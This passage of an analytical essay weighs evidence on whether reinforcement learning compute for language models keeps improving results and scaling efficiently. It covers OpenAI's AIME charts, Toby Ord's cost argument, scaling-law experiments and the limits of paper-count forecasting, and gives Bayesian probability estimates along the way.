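The DeepSeek figure comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) and corresponds to 100,000 hours on one type of Nvidia chip. The other estimates come from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Ord worked mostly from charts, and his estimates are not entirely consistent. Two tenfold increases from 1% would put GPT-5's reinforcement learning level with its pretraining, but Ord thinks OpenAI had not quite reached that point.

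OpenAI's charts also show how scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose with reinforcement learning compute. A 100-fold increase in compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. On another version of the test, a 10,000-fold increase that continued through o3 raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Both are gains of 15 to 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

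When the scores are converted with the S-shaped formula behind Epoch's index, they rise by about 0.69 units per tenfold increase on the first chart and 0.76 on the second, with no sign of slowing. However, OpenAI chose which charts to publish, and its curves show scores during training. A score partway through a long run may be lower than the score a run planned for that smaller budget would reach.

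Ord separates two effects in the o1 results. Reinforcement learning raised the score even with chains of reasoning of the same length. It also let the model make good use of chains about 30 times longer, which brought a much larger gain. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* develops the same point. Only the first effect counts under the definition of improving used here. An ablation of reinforcement learning would remove both effects, so another analyst could reasonably credit the method with the whole gain.

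These results are the strongest evidence so far, with ratios of perhaps 10 for improving and 3 for scaling. Multiplying all the ratios for improving gives odds of about 33 to 1, or a probability of 97%. That is a little too high, because the runner-up paper and OpenAI's charts partly measure the same thing. Without the paper counts, the probability would still be 95%.

### The dispute over cost

Ord accepts that more reinforcement learning brings higher scores, but he argues that it does so inefficiently and that developers will soon be unable to afford it. His argument has four steps.

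1. On OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in inference took scores from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning had half the slope, so the same gain would take a 10,000-fold increase.
2. Epoch AI and a 2021 paper by Jones both estimate that a 1,000-fold increase in inference is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining. A hundredfold increase is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4.
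3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, so matching one GPT generation would take about a 1,000,000-fold increase.
4. Early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training cost, and later ones will multiply the whole cost.

The last step is simple arithmetic. Each row of this table brings about the same gain as tripling inference.

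| Reinforcement learning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training cost. He thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump beyond GPT-5, and that cheap scaling would then end. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* suggests similar timing, projecting that reasoning compute, after growing tenfold every few months, will catch up with total training compute and then grow only about fourfold a year.

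The arithmetic in the table is sound, so the dispute is mainly about the slope. Ord took the slope from one company's models on one kind of mathematics test, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that the slope and the ceiling depend on the training method. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot. A better method could therefore make each tenfold increase in compute worth more, but some methods will reach a ceiling and stop improving however much compute a developer uses.

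The second step is weaker. Jones studied board games, which are very different from language models, and Ord calls the comparison with pretraining an educated guess. A chain of estimates that ends in a factor of a million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Developers can also turn inference into training by letting a model reason at length, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training the next model on them. They then pay for some of the gain only once, whereas Ord treats inference as a cost they pay every time someone uses the model. How much of the gain the next model keeps is an empirical question. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, adds in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that longer reasoning lets models plan and use tools such as search, which a mathematics test doesn't measure. SemiAnalysis expects scaling to continue but also describes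 new bottlenecks in computing infrastructure.

### Evidence from scaling experiments

Several experiments have tested whether researchers can predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a run of 100,000 chip-hours closely followed a curve fitted to its early stages. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) describes training 63 language models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. A formula fitted to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how efficiently a model of 72 billion would learn. The test was fair, but the 72-billion-parameter model was only a little more than twice the size of the largest model in the fit.

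The most careful test so far is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026). The team trained agents at Google DeepMind on Starpilot and Craftax, two games with procedurally generated levels, and used small runs to predict the best settings, the best network size and the final performance of larger runs. With ten times the compute, the predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings found in a wide search. The largest run used about 100 times more compute than the first experiments and set a record of 54.0% on Craftax.

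Their result depended on how they measured performance. The average game score did not extrapolate reliably, because rewards do not track learning smoothly. Zheng and colleagues switched to Elo, the rating system used in chess, and counted an agent as the winner on a level if it scored higher than its rival. Elo rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. By the standard Elo formula, an agent with ten times as much compute as its rival would win on roughly four levels out of five.

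Zheng and colleagues warn against assuming that every environment has such a law. In Craftax, the best network size did not always grow with compute, which they connect to a known problem where learning one part of a task interferes with learning another. Their largest run used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the 10²⁵ that Ord gives for pretraining a leading model.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution about extrapolating the gains from RL in language models. Under simplifying assumptions, including a single training problem, two simple formulas closely describe the effect of training, but only over a limited range of compute. A million-fold extrapolation goes far outside any such range, which weakens Ord's third step as much as it weakens any confident forecast that the gains will continue.

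Together these experiments justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of scaling. Among the 2026 systems, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, so progress has clearly not stalled. But OpenAI does not seem to have published how much reinforcement learning went into either model, and the gain could have come from something else, so a further ratio of 1.2 seems fair. The odds in favor of scaling are then about 5.6 to 1, a probability of 85%.

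A third claim is that the method scales efficiently, meaning that another tenfold increase would take less compute than getting the same gain from pretraining or inference. Starting from even odds, a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 for Ord's argument and about 1.5 for the replies gives this claim a probability of about 31%. Published compute figures for one 2026 model trained at two levels of reinforcement learning would change this estimate more than all the evidence so far.

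### What paper counts alone would have suggested

Reinforcement learning's share of papers at the main conferences was about the same in 2025 as in 2017, although paper counts in early 2019 suggested that it would be the next dominant method. It had been growing for several years in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, after an earlier rise in neural networks, and results in games and robotics supported the same conclusion. Gwern's list for 2019 also includes *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early example of the use of reinforcement learning that later mattered most, but a paper count gives it no more weight than any other paper.

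In 2022, the counts looked like those of a mature field. "Deep reinforcement learning" had dropped out of ICLR's twenty most common keywords. Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning criteria picked out offline reinforcement learning as a topic about to surge, but it did not. An analyst using these measures would have expected steady growth, probably led by offline reinforcement learning. The important development that year was instead the use of human preferences to train InstructGPT.

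In 2025, an analyst could have concluded from the share of papers that reinforcement learning was a stable topic that language models had overtaken, or from the NeurIPS analysis that it was a dominant field growing faster than any other. Neither measure would have revealed that developers had increased the method's compute perhaps a million-fold. The early-warning criteria could not have flagged reinforcement learning either, because they exclude topics with more than 300 papers a year. They did flag "reasoning", which included much of the new work on reinforcement learning, but only in the 2025 data, after o1 had appeared.
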